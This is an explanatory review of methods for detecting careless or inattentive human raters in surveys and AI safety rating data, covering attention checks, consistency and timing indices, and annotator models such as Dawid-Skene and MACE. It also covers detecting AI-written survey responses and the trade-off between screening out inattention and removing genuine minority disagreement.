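The company YouGov runs the Cooperative Election Study, a large annual survey of Americans, and removes people who answer too fast, skip too many questions, give the same answer too often or write nonsense. To see what remained after this screening, researchers looked for respondents who supported both always allowing abortion as a matter of choice and making it illegal in all circumstances, or both increasing and decreasing the number of police by 10%.

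About 5% of respondents in 2020 and 6% in 2022 contradicted themselves on each of the two pairs of items. About 2% contradicted themselves on both pairs, and another 7–8% on only one. Those who contradicted themselves on both finished the survey several minutes faster than everyone else. About 60% of them returned for the second wave, compared with over 85% of people who never contradicted themselves.

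These figures miss some careless people, since someone choosing at random between "support" and "oppose" would support both policies in a pair only a quarter of the time. The researchers estimate that the two pairs together catch between 44% and 75% of the inattentive respondents who survived YouGov's screening. That would put the true share of inattentive respondents at roughly 12–23% if everyone who contradicted themselves was inattentive. Some may have been paying attention, since 53% of the people who were shown their contradictory answers about the police in a 2021 follow-up question said they had meant both.

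Dropping everyone who contradicted themselves had a trivial effect on the overall estimates of how people voted, but a much larger effect on the estimates for small groups. Of 60,000 respondents, 839 said they were transgender, and 29% of those had contradicted themselves at least once, three times the rate in the whole sample. Among the transgender respondents who said they had voted, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 59 points with the contradictory respondents included and by 69 points without them.

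This is another case of errors inflating a rare answer, as when citizens were mistakenly counted as non-citizens. Weighting can make the problem worse. In 2020, people who contradicted themselves twice resembled groups that were hard to recruit, so the survey gave them an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for people who never contradicted themselves. An AI project that weights its raters to match a population could amplify careless answers in the same way.

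### Why a large sample can seem safe

The stable voting estimates are compatible with the fishing-game results, where larger samples made false correlations more likely to be significant. The voting result concerns the size of an error, while the fishing-game result concerns whether a test can distinguish an error from zero.

The size of the error depends on the share of careless respondents and how much their answers differ from everyone else's. Suppose 2% of respondents are careless, and 60% of them choose a certain candidate, compared with 50% of the other respondents. The candidate's measured support would be 50.2%, whether the survey has 600 respondents or 60,000. An error of 0.2 points would rarely change anyone's conclusions.

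If the same 2% differ from other respondents as much as in the paranoia example (by 2 standard deviations on one measure and 1.5 in the opposite direction on another), they create a false correlation of about −0.06, whatever the sample size. In a standard test, that correlation would be significant in about 16% of samples of 300 people and almost all samples of 10,000.

The stable voting estimates are also weak evidence that estimates of rare harms would be stable, because voting for a major candidate is a common answer. If 2% of the people left after a good check are inattentive and click at random, a true harm rate of 2% will be measured as about 3%.

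### Warning people in advance

Many surveys warn people that the questions include attention checks and that careless answers may cost them their pay. Brühlmann and colleagues tested such a warning on 812 MTurk workers, who answered 300 personality statements for $1.82. One group saw no warning, one saw the warning, and one had to type it out before continuing. The warning appeared as an image so that workers couldn't copy and paste it.

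| Group | People who finished | Failed at least one of six checks |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 289 | 45% |
| Saw the warning | 294 | 48% |
| Typed the warning | 229 | 37% |

Seeing the warning made no significant difference on any of nine measures of carelessness. Half of the workers spent eight seconds or less on the warning page, so many probably didn't read it. Those who typed the warning gave somewhat more consistent answers and described themselves as more diligent, but they had just typed out a threat to their pay, which gave them a reason to claim diligence. The drop in failed checks could have been due to chance.

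Typing the warning may not have made anyone more attentive. If each group began with about 290 people, around 60 quit the typing group when they saw what they had to type. Compared with the group that saw no warning, the typing group had 45 fewer people who failed a check and 15 fewer who passed them all. If three quarters of those who quit would have failed a check, their departure alone would explain the lower failure rate.

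A developer might welcome that outcome, since careless workers who leave can't spoil the data, but some attentive workers leave too. Typing the warning also took a median of more than three minutes in a task meant to last 15. The trial admitted any adult living in the United States, whatever their record on past MTurk tasks. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one that Brühlmann and colleagues cite, a warning raised the share of people passing a check by eight percentage points.

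Challenging people during a survey doesn't seem to help much either. In the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, some people contradicted themselves about the police, and researchers asked a random half of them whether they had meant to. Of those asked, 33% later contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those not asked. The people who were asked also didn't slow down on later pages.

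Some researchers worry that checks offend people or make them answer later questions differently. Olamijuwon reviews this debate and cites two more recent studies in which instructed items had no such effect. None of this research involved people rating AI outputs. These raters usually work for longer and may hope for more work from the same developer, so a warning might matter more to them.

### AI-written answers

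All these checks work only if the right answer must come from a person who has read the question, which is no longer true. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites experiments by Westwood in 2025 in which language models passed nearly all of the attention checks they were given. Developers had begun to anticipate this earlier. The instructed item in the 2024 assertiveness survey told people to choose 6 and any language model reading it to choose 1.

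AI systems can pass attention checks, but that doesn't show how many workers use them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 people in total and found that the share of responses written with AI help ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. Nobody in these surveys had handed the whole task to an AI agent that could operate a web browser. The sample was small, but the difference between platforms is similar to the one for human carelessness.

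Asking people not to use AI, or blocking copy and paste, reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. One likely reason is that people who want to avoid the work may write careless answers instead. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and writing questions aimed at AI systems.

Platforms have responded by looking for signs of AI use beyond the answers themselves. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study that recruited about 500 people on Prolific, reports that the platform uses many detection tools and cites a comparison of human respondents with 240 AI agent runs. In that comparison, 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, but only 17% of the agents did. Almost no respondents connected from the kinds of server addresses that AI agents typically use.

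The video check rejected 83% of AI agents and passed 98% of real people. If agents supplied 5% of the submissions, the check would cut their share to about 0.9% of those accepted. If they supplied only 0.5%, more than four in five of the rejected submissions would come from real people. Newer agents may pass more often, so a platform would have to keep measuring how many the check rejects. The check also can't detect a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot to do the ratings.

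Unlike random clicks, AI-written ratings would bring the biases of AI judges into safety data, such as higher scores for answers that open with an apology. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn partly from another model's judgments. Attention checks would make the ratings look like the most trustworthy in the dataset, because an AI system reads every output, recognises the harmless dog and seldom contradicts itself.

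## Screening by timing, answer patterns and models of raters

An attention check tests a rater only when it appears, but ordinary ratings cover the whole session and are often timed. Developers can look for signs of carelessness in these data by calculating an index for each rater or by fitting a statistical model to everyone's ratings at once. Survey researchers have tested most of these methods on questionnaires. None of the comparative tests below involved people rating AI outputs for harm.

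### Three raters and six indices

Suppose three raters score outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Each sees a pancake recipe, a bomb recipe, a weather report, an insult and a guide to picking locks, then the same five again in the same order. Other raters give these outputs average scores of 1, 5, 1, 3 and 2.

| Rater | First showing | Second showing |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1, 5, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 5, 1, 4, 2 |
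| Random | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 4, 5, 1 |
| Straightliner | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The next table gives six indices for each rater, with invented times.

| Index | Attentive | Random | Straightliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per output | 24 seconds | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest run of identical answers | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of all ten answers | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0 |
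| Average gap between two scores for the same output | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Correlation between the two showings | 0.97 | −0.38 | Undefined |
| Squared distance from the usual pattern | 1 | 55 | 42 |

Response time is the total time divided by the number of outputs. Screening by response time catches people who rush, whatever pattern they click, but misses distracted people who answer slowly. Brühlmann and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed cut-off. Alarcon and Lee mention one rule of thumb, a minimum average of two seconds per questionnaire item. This would be far too lenient for AI outputs, because a 150-word answer takes nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute.

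Checking for long runs of identical answers catches straightliners but misses almost all other inattentive raters. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale rarely gives the same answer more than three or four times in a row, and a rater who alternates between 1 and 2 never gives the same answer twice in a row. In the Turkish questionnaire study by Ertuna and colleagues, people who failed an instructed item had an average longest run of 15, compared with 9 for those who passed. The standard deviation among those who failed was 9, so many of them must have had runs of ordinary length.

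A lower limit on the spread of a person's answers also catches a rater who alternates between neighbouring options. In the example, the spread can't separate random clicking from careful rating, because the outputs range from harmless to very harmful. If nearly all the outputs were harmless, the random clicker's spread would be much larger than the attentive rater's, so a developer may need an upper limit too.

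Repeated items have the opposite weakness. They expose workers who click at random but miss straightliners, who give the same answer every time. Correlating a worker's first and second answers doesn't catch straightliners either, because the correlation is undefined when the answers never vary.

Survey researchers usually calculate this correlation from matched items, such as Kay's pairs of opposite statements or pairs that attentive people answer alike. They can find such pairs in the data. Brühlmann and colleagues found 352 pairs of statements with a correlation of at least 0.60 in their 300-statement questionnaire. No pair had a negative correlation as strong as −0.60, so for opposites they used pairs with correlations of −0.144 or stronger. A related index, even–odd consistency, splits each scale into two halves and checks whether a person's scores on the halves agree.

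Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a whole set of answers is. If *x* is the list of a person's answers, *m* the list of average answers and *S* the table of covariances between items, the squared distance is

(*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*).

The formula adds up the squared gaps between a person's answers and the average answer to each item, adjusting for how much each item varies and how the items are correlated. In the example, I assumed that the scores for each output have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated across outputs, so the distance is the sum of the squared gaps. An ordinary rater's distance would then be about 10, because each of the ten answers adds about 1 on average.

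Both careless raters stand out on this index, but it misses careless people whose answers happen to lie near the averages. Like some other screens, it can also flag sincere people whose answers are unusual.

### Why AI ratings need different versions

If all ten outputs had been as harmless as the pancake recipe, the straightliner's scores would have been perfect, and only the timing would have looked suspicious. When 2% of outputs are harmful, a rater who never makes a mistake has a 36% chance of labelling 50 outputs in a row "safe". A limit on run length would therefore exclude many of the best raters.

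The developer can instead check which outputs fall within the run. Suppose a run of 40 "safe" labels includes four outputs that 90% of other raters flagged. An attentive rater who judged like the others would miss all four about one time in 10,000.

Run length is more useful in preference tasks, provided the developer randomises which answer appears on the left. The correct side is then unpredictable, and a careful rater who compares 100 pairs has about a 1 in 400 chance of choosing the same side 15 times in a row.

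Matched items are also harder to find among AI outputs. A questionnaire asks several questions about each trait, whereas each output is about something different. Even outputs on the same theme can deserve very different scores, as prompts on the same theme did in PluriHarms. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing raters the same output twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer, but the repeats use up paid rating time.

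Mahalanobis distance requires everyone to rate the same outputs. It also requires more raters than outputs, because otherwise the covariance matrix *S* can't be inverted. PluriHarms had 100 raters and 150 prompts, so the standard formula wouldn't work. A simpler substitute is the average squared difference between a rater's score for each output and the other raters' average score for it. This works even if each rater sees a different selection of outputs, but it ignores correlations between the ratings of different outputs.

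A developer who also gives raters a questionnaire should calculate separate indices for the rating task and the questionnaire, because in the fishing-game study, task and questionnaire screens mostly flagged different people.

### Raters who stop attending partway

An index averaged over a whole session can miss a rater who worked carefully for an hour and then stopped trying. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (Welz and Alfons, 2023) presents CODERS, a method that looks for the item at which each person's pattern of answers changes.

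CODERS follows two series of numbers through the questionnaire. The first comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each person's answers into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the answers from them. Welz and Alfons recommend one number for each trait that the questionnaire measures. Attentive answers follow patterns that the network can learn, so it reconstructs them well, but it can't predict random clicks. The error for each answer is

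((answer − reconstruction) ÷ (number of options − 1))².

On a five-point scale, the error is 0.56 when the network reconstructs an answer of 5 as 2, and 0.0025 when it reconstructs a 3 as 2.8. In one illustration, a simulated person answers 300 items and starts clicking at random at the 183rd, so the errors should be larger from there on.

The second series records runs of identical answers and repeated patterns such as 1-2-3-4-5, which catches people who stop reading and click in a fixed order. A statistical test then searches both series for a lasting change, while limiting how often it flags attentive people. The researcher can keep the answers before the change and treat the rest as missing, which preserves good data that other screens would discard.

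The method was accurate in Welz and Alfons's simulations. But it detects the point at which a person becomes careless, so it misses anyone who is careless from the first item. Welz and Alfons therefore recommend using it in addition to other screens.

The autoencoder relies on several questions per trait, so it doesn't suit most AI ratings. The same idea could work with a rater's disagreements with the majority, though I know of no test of this. Suppose a rater labels 100 outputs in shuffled order and disagrees with the majority on 6 of the first 60 and 20 of the last 40. If the 26 disagreements had been evenly spread, about 15.6 would have come in the first 60, so there are 9.6 too few. The developer calculates this shortfall or surplus at every dividing point and takes the largest. If the rater's attention were steady, the largest would exceed about 6 only one time in 20, so this rater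 probably changed near the 60th output.

When harm is rare, tracking how often a rater disagrees with the majority would miss one who starts marking everything "safe", because the majority nearly always chooses "safe" too. A sudden drop in the time the rater spends per word would be a better clue.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several people rate each output, a developer can judge each rater by how often the others agree with them. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used this check on MTurk workers who labelled Reddit posts as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither. Agreement between workers was 0.746 and 0.710 in the first two batches of 1,000 posts, below the expected level of about 0.80. Several prolific workers had been labelling posts without reading them, although all the workers had approval rates of at least 98% and had completed at least 1,000 tasks.

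The researchers calculated how often each worker's label matched the majority of the seven others who labelled the same post. After they removed the offending workers and collected replacement labels, agreement rose to 0.866 and 0.908. Part of that rise was inevitable, because removing people who disagree raises agreement.

Most of the posts were truly "neither", so this method shares a weakness with harmless attention checks. If 90% of posts were "neither", a worker who chose that label every time would agree with a correct majority on 90% of posts, while one who chose at random among the three labels would agree on only 33%.

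The next table shows how the share of careless raters affects the method, assuming that attentive raters are always right and that seven other people label each output "safe" or "harmful".

| Careless share | Attentive rater's agreement with the majority, if careless raters click at random | Harmful outputs that the majority misses, if careless raters always click "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% | 0.3% |
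| 30% | 99% | 13% |
| 60% | 87% | 71% |

A random clicker agrees with the majority only half the time, so attentive raters still stand out even when most of the others click at random. But if most of the others always click "safe", the attentive raters who flag harmful outputs look like the careless ones.

A rater's agreement with the majority also treats every mistake alike. A statistical model published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, and estimates the true labels at the same time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which applies it to language models that label text, gives the equations. For "safe" and "harmful" labels, the steps are:

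1. Start with a rough probability that each output is harmful, such as the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the overall harm rate and, for each rater, how often they flag harmful outputs and how often they flag safe ones. An output with a 70% probability of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful output and 0.3 of a safe one.
3. Recalculate each output's probability, starting from the harm rate and giving each label the weight that the rater's record deserves.
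4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimate of the harm rate is 10%. One rater flags 90% of harmful outputs and 2% of safe ones, while two others each flag half of the harmful outputs and half of the safe ones. The first rater flags an output and the other two call it safe. The odds that it is harmful start at 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11. The first rater's flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. The other two labels each multiply them by 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1, leaving them unchanged. The final odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, although the majority called the output safe.

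Dawid–Skene can disregard random clickers and straightliners, such as a rater who always clicks "safe", because their labels don't depend on whether the output is harmful. It is less reliable when careless raters share a shortcut that depends on the output, such as labeling anything with an apology safe. The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it can treat the agreement this shortcut produces as evidence that the raters are accurate.

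The method also works less well when harmful outputs are rare. If a rater labels 200 outputs and 2% are harmful, only four show whether the rater catches harm. Someone who reads a random half of the outputs and clicks "safe" on the rest would still label about 99% correctly and have a 6% chance of catching all four harmful ones.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) models carelessness more directly. It assumes that for each item the rater either gives the true label or is "spamming", which means choosing a label by personal preference regardless of the item. If a rater gives the true label with probability θ and otherwise picks "safe" with probability *q*, they will call a harmful output safe with probability (1 − θ)*q*. The model estimates θ and *q* for every rater, and a low θ suggests guessing.

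This closely matches the definition of careless responding, but MACE has no separate category for honest mistakes or different opinions, so it counts them as spamming. In simulations that mixed spam with real disagreement between groups, *NUTMEG* (2025) found that MACE's competence estimates correlated at 0.58 with raters' true competence. The paper's own model, which allows groups to have different true answers, reached 0.81.

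MACE ranks raters but doesn't set a cut-off below which they count as spammers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) notes that other researchers chose their cut-off empirically, and in its own tests treated a chosen number of the lowest-ranked raters as spammers.

Other models allow for difficult items, so that a careful rater isn't penalised for missing a hard one. In GLAD, which *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) lists among the established methods, the chance of a correct label is

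1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)).

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. A rater with an ability of 0 is right half the time on every item.

Preference data need a different version of the rater model because the outputs have rewards rather than true labels. The simplest approach adds a number η for each worker to the Bradley–Terry model. The worker follows the shared preference with probability η and reverses it otherwise, so someone who flips a coin has an η of 0.5 and no influence on the rewards. Shejole and colleagues found an advantage for such models after adding spammers to the face data, and the advantage also held in the reading-passage data.

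### Separating severity from erratic scoring

A rater who gives unusually low harm scores may simply have a high bar for calling something harmful. Rasch models estimate that bar separately for each rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to a collection of 50,070 social media comments. In all, 11,143 people had rated the comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The model compares each answer option with the one just below it:

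ln(chance of the higher answer ÷ chance of the lower answer) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the higher answer.

"Severity" here means how high a rater's bar is for flagging a comment, so more severe raters flag fewer comments. In a simplified yes-or-no version of the model, suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are zero. A rater with a severity of 0 flags it 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 flags it 27% of the time. Both raters can fit the model perfectly because it accounts for this difference.

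Sachdeva and Boudol used the human ratings to set the scale and then measured nine language models on it. All nine had a lower severity than the median person, meaning a lower threshold for choosing a more hateful answer. Severity ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised severity for four of the nine models.

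They studied severity and bias, not carelessness. To find erratic raters, an analyst would also look at two measures of fit, outfit and infit. Outfit is the average squared surprise of a rater's answers. If the model gives a probability *p* that the rater will answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the squared surprise is (1 − *p*)/*p* for a "yes" and *p*/(1 − *p*) for a "no". Infit gives less weight to answers for which *p* is close to 0 or 1, so a single slip on one of them affects it less.

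If the model gives a 5% chance that a rater will flag an output, flagging it contributes 19 to the rater's outfit average and not flagging it contributes 0.05. A rater who flags such outputs 5% of the time averages 1, while one who clicks at random and flags half of them averages about 9.5. In practice, the random clicker would score lower, because the extra flags also reduce the estimate of their severity. A rater who always clicks "safe" would get a very high severity estimate and show no misfit, so outfit would not detect them.

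### Which methods catch more

Comparing these methods fairly requires knowing who was careless, so in *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) told some participants to be careless. In their first experiment, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself, then rated his personality on 60 statements. The researchers randomly assigned 119 of them to answer honestly, 118 to get through the questionnaire as fast as possible without being caught, and 120 to do so only for the last third.

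The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen careless person as more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Careless on the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three infrequency items | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Longest run | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Spread of answers | No better than chance | 0.62 |
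| Matched items (similar) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Matched items (opposite) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Split-half consistency, averaged over many random splits | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with the average person's answers | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Rasch outfit | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All effective indices combined | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Response time was much better at identifying people who were careless throughout than people who became careless partway, presumably because forty careful answers hid twenty fast ones in the second group. Outfit was better at identifying people who became careless partway, probably because the model could estimate their views from their earlier honest answers, which made the later careless ones unexpected. When every answer was careless, the model had no honest answers for comparison.

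The longest run of identical answers and the spread of answers performed poorly partly because these people were trying not to be caught, so they had reason to avoid straightlining (giving the same answer repeatedly), which is the easiest habit to spot. Both measures might do better with workers who don't expect their answers to be checked.

Combining the indices helped most when the researchers allowed few false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the full combination caught 73% of the wholly careless people and 69% of the partly careless ones, compared with 47% and 35% for the infrequency items. If 15% of raters were careless throughout, they would make up about 9% of those who passed a screen based on the infrequency items and about 5% of those who passed one based on the combination.

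A developer doesn't need all the indices. Split-half consistency, response time and the correlation with the average person together detected wholly careless people with an AUC of 0.94, almost as high as the full set. Response time, spread and longest run, which take the least programming, reached 0.89, but response time alone reached 0.87.

These results probably overstate how well the combinations work, because Goldammer and colleagues seem to have chosen the weights and tested them on the same people. The combinations were also compared with only three infrequency items, and a longer set would catch more inattentive respondents. The best index, split-half consistency, needs several questions per trait, so the result may not apply to AI ratings at all.

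Mixture models are another way to combine the evidence. They treat each person as either attentive, with answers that depend on the questions, or careless, with answers that don't, and calculate the probability that each person is careless. In *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) tested one on simulated questionnaires with 500 respondents, of whom either none or 10% were careless.

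When nobody was careless, the usual statistical comparison never favoured the mixture model. When 10% of people were careless, the model always detected straightlining, but estimated the share of straightliners at as little as 6%. With random clicking or a preference for certain answers, the estimate reached nearly 14% if the questionnaire had only five similar items, all worded in the same direction. In every condition, the model correctly classified more than 90% of attentive people. It caught more of the careless ones when the questionnaire was longer and its items differed more in how readily people agreed with them.

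This suggests that mixture models would work better on a set of AI outputs that ranges from harmless to appalling than on one in which nearly everything is harmless. That inference is based on simulated questionnaire responses. Goldammer and colleagues cite an experiment by Niessen and colleagues in which the indices caught far fewer real careless respondents than computer-generated ones.

### Cut-offs in an AI evaluation framework

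Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, published explicit cut-offs for an AI evaluation that uses human raters. Their framework tests whether people notice when someone has altered an image to fool an image-recognition system. Each Prolific participant rates 100 images, half of them altered, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), along with six attention checks. Anyone who fails two or more checks is out. Fazlija and colleagues also recommend excluding people who cross any of these limits:

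| Index | Exclude if |
|---|---|
| Average time per image | 2.5 seconds or less |
| Longest run of identical answers | 11 or more |
| Average run length | 2.14 or more |
| Median run length | 2 or more |
| Spread of ratings for real images | Below 0.39 |
| Spread of ratings for altered images | Above 1.81 |

They set these limits at the most extreme 1% of their own participants. With 346 people, each limit depends on the three or four most unusual, all of whom had already passed the attention checks. A percentile limit also flags the same share of the original sample however many people were careless. Each rule would have excluded about 1% of participants even if everyone had been attentive, and could have caught at most a twentieth of the careless participants if 20% had been careless.

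The median rule looks like a mistake. According to the appendix, 195 of the 196 participants in the first three experiments had a median run length of two, so the rule as printed would exclude nearly everyone.

The limits also depend on the task. A run of 11 identical answers is suspicious when half of the images are altered, but almost every attentive rater would exceed it when labelling mostly harmless outputs. Faster participants tended to do better at spotting altered images, perhaps because clear cases take only a glance, so the time limit also needs care.

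Fazlija and colleagues then tried rules that excluded people who crossed several more lenient limits. Among 187 participants from the first three experiments, no combination changed the average rating of real images by more than about 0.04 points, or of altered images by more than about 0.015, so the team doesn't recommend these rules.

Random clicks average zero on this scale, so removing random clickers should raise the average for real images towards +2 and lower the average for altered images towards −2. With stricter filtering, the average for altered images did move towards −2, but the average for real images moved away from +2. The filters therefore seem to have removed people with a different rating style more than random clickers.

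They also tried Mahalanobis distance and even–odd consistency, but the results were inconclusive. They couldn't use the correlation between each participant's answers and the average person's, because everyone saw a different random selection of images.

A developer with a few raters known to be attentive could base the cut-offs on their behaviour, for example at a level that 5% of them would cross. This sets the false-alarm rate for similar raters, but it doesn't show how many careless raters would pass the screening. Uglanova and colleagues point out that small changes in a cut-off can greatly change how many people it excludes. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

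## Telling inattention from real disagreement

A strict cut-off removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful people with unusual views. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religious minority. People from that minority make up 15% of the raters, and 80% of them call the joke harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall, 20.5% of raters call it harmful. If the cut-off removed the whole minority for disagreeing with most raters, the figure would fall to 10%. If there were no cut-off and a tenth of the ratings were random clicks, the figure would rise to about 23%. In this example, the cut-off would distort the figure far more than the random clicks would.

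By contrast, no attentive rater calls a pancake recipe harmful, so removing unusual raters loses no real opinions about it. If those raters stayed, random clicks would make the recipe look harmful 5% of the time.

### Keeping disagreement or removing raters

One reason to keep unusual raters is that many harm ratings have no correct answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a cautionary tale about researchers who classified television shows by violence. They worked so hard to make their raters agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would have agreed with. Unusual raters may also know something that others don't. In STAR, for example, people from the group under attack reported more violations than other raters did.

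The case for excluding careless ratings is that a click isn't an opinion about a joke if the person never read it. Careless clicks also make minority views harder to detect. In the example above, the minority and everyone else differ by 70 percentage points, but the gap would shrink to 63 if a tenth of each group's ratings were random.

Zorowitz and colleagues make a similar argument about psychiatric patients. Someone whose symptoms lead them to agree that they competed in the 1917 Olympics may be truly ill, but a questionnaire they can't answer truthfully measures their illness poorly. Likewise, a rater who is too exhausted to read may belong to a group whose views the developer needs, but that rater's clicks don't convey those views.

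Kraus and Kroll reject both keeping every answer and treating all disagreement as error. They place rating tasks on a scale from those with one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, to those where people draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. Differences between raters are mistakes in the first kind of task and worth recording in the second. Safety evaluations usually mix the two. Nearly everyone who reads a bomb recipe will call it harmful, but careful readers will disagree about whether a joke is. A developer can therefore use the clear cases to check whether raters are paying attention, and keep every attentive rater's opinion on the contested ones.

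Kraus and Kroll asked 86 people on Prolific whether questions from the PRISM dataset called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each person judged ten questions and one control question, and the researchers excluded the six who got the control question wrong. Agreement among the other 80 was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

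Random clicking probably explains little of that disagreement. If the control question offered the same three answers as the others (yes, maybe and no), a random clicker would pass it a third of the time. With six failures, we would then expect about three random clickers to have remained, which would lower alpha only from about 0.23 to 0.21. The rest of the disagreement could come from sincere differences, or from skimming that one control question can't detect. The researchers also chose questions on which two automated filters disagreed, so many were probably hard to judge.

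### Agreement with others and with oneself

Screening raters by how often they agree with the majority can't distinguish a careful dissenter from someone clicking at random. Suppose raters label 20 outputs "safe" or "harmful", then relabel them later. The majority calls four bomb recipes harmful and the other 16 outputs safe, including ten jokes about a religious minority.

| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with own first labels |
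|---|---|---|
| Attentive, shares the majority view | 100% | 100% |
| Attentive, considers the jokes harmful | 50% | 100% |
| Clicks at random | About 50% | About 50% |
| Always clicks "safe" | 80% | 100% |

If the developer required 70% agreement with the majority, the screen would remove the dissenter and the random clicker but keep the person who always clicks "safe". The Dawid–Skene model would also penalize the dissenter, by treating their ten flags on the jokes as errors. Requiring 70% agreement with one's own earlier labels would remove only the random clicker. The developer could then catch the person who always clicks "safe" by looking at the bomb recipes, which the dissenter flagged and this person did not.

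A self-consistency check needs many repeated items to work well. With three repeats, a random clicker has a 1 in 8 chance of matching all three earlier labels. With 20 repeats and a pass mark of 15, a random clicker has a 2% chance of passing, while an attentive person who repeats 90% of their labels on average would pass 99% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between the two showings of an item. They suggest making repeats 5–8% of a person's work, so each rater would need to judge roughly 190 to 400 items. That is more than the 150 prompts in PluriHarms or the 55 images in DIVE. The added cost is modest for larger projects. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents a rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

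Honest raters can also fail a self-consistency check because they are undecided. A rater with a 70% chance of repeating each label on borderline outputs would reach the pass mark of 15 out of 20 only 42% of the time. Repeating clearly harmful and clearly harmless outputs reduces this problem. Even then, a consistent rater may be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who misunderstands what "helpful" means can apply the same misunderstanding every time.

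### Who fails attention checks

Attention checks don't ask for an opinion, so they are less likely than agreement screens to remove people for their views. But they may still remove people from some groups more often than others. Partly for this reason, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) left checks out of *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which compared 29,259 human answers with language models' answers. They cite Alvarez and colleagues on how checks can leave young and less educated people under-represented, and Silber and colleagues on people who fail deliberately because they find the checks controlling.

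Leaving out attention checks probably had little effect on Street and colleagues' results, because they used the majority's answer to each true-or-false question and random clicks seldom change that answer, but a developer measuring a rare harm doesn't have that protection.

Evidence about age and education is mixed. Olamijuwon found that passing attention checks was associated with age and sex, even though everyone in the survey was between 18 and 24. He also cites a study that found no differences by age, gender or motivation, a result its researchers attributed to their small student sample. Other work he cites found differences by education and race. The closest evidence in AI safety data is that most of the raters removed from DICES were men, but they were removed after a manual review, not because of attention checks.

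A search found no study of whether failure differs by language. It plausibly does, since finding an instruction in the middle of a paragraph takes reading skill as well as attention. Olamijuwon admitted only people who could read English, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

When one group fails an attention check more often than others, its members may be reading less carefully, which is what the check is meant to detect. But the check may instead be harder for them, in which case it discards good ratings. Failure rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

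The resulting bias is often small. Suppose a fifth of attentive raters read in a second language, and a check wrongly rejects 15% of them but only 5% of the others. Their share of the sample falls from 20% to 18.3%. If 40% of second-language raters and 20% of the others call an output harmful, the overall figure falls from 24% to 23.7%. The developer can correct this by giving the remaining second-language raters about 12% more weight, provided that those who passed have the same views as those who failed. By comparison, removing the religious minority halved the measured harm of the joke, because that screen selected people by their opinions.

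Mental illness raises the same concern, because depression can make it hard to concentrate. To test whether depression leads people to fail attention checks, Zorowitz and colleagues put checks into questionnaires that 35 people with diagnosed depression and 17 healthy people completed at home. They recruited both groups through a research centre rather than an online marketplace, and some people took part more than once. The depressed patients failed at least one check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%), and the healthy group in 6 of 20 (30%).

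The sample is too small to establish whether patients fail more often. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from a failure rate 31 percentage points lower among patients to one 16 points higher. Repeat sessions from the same people make the uncertainty somewhat larger. Zorowitz and colleagues also compared the explanations directly and found that the data favoured equal failure rates over a higher rate among patients by 2.9 to 1, just short of the 3 to 1 that researchers usually treat as meaningful.

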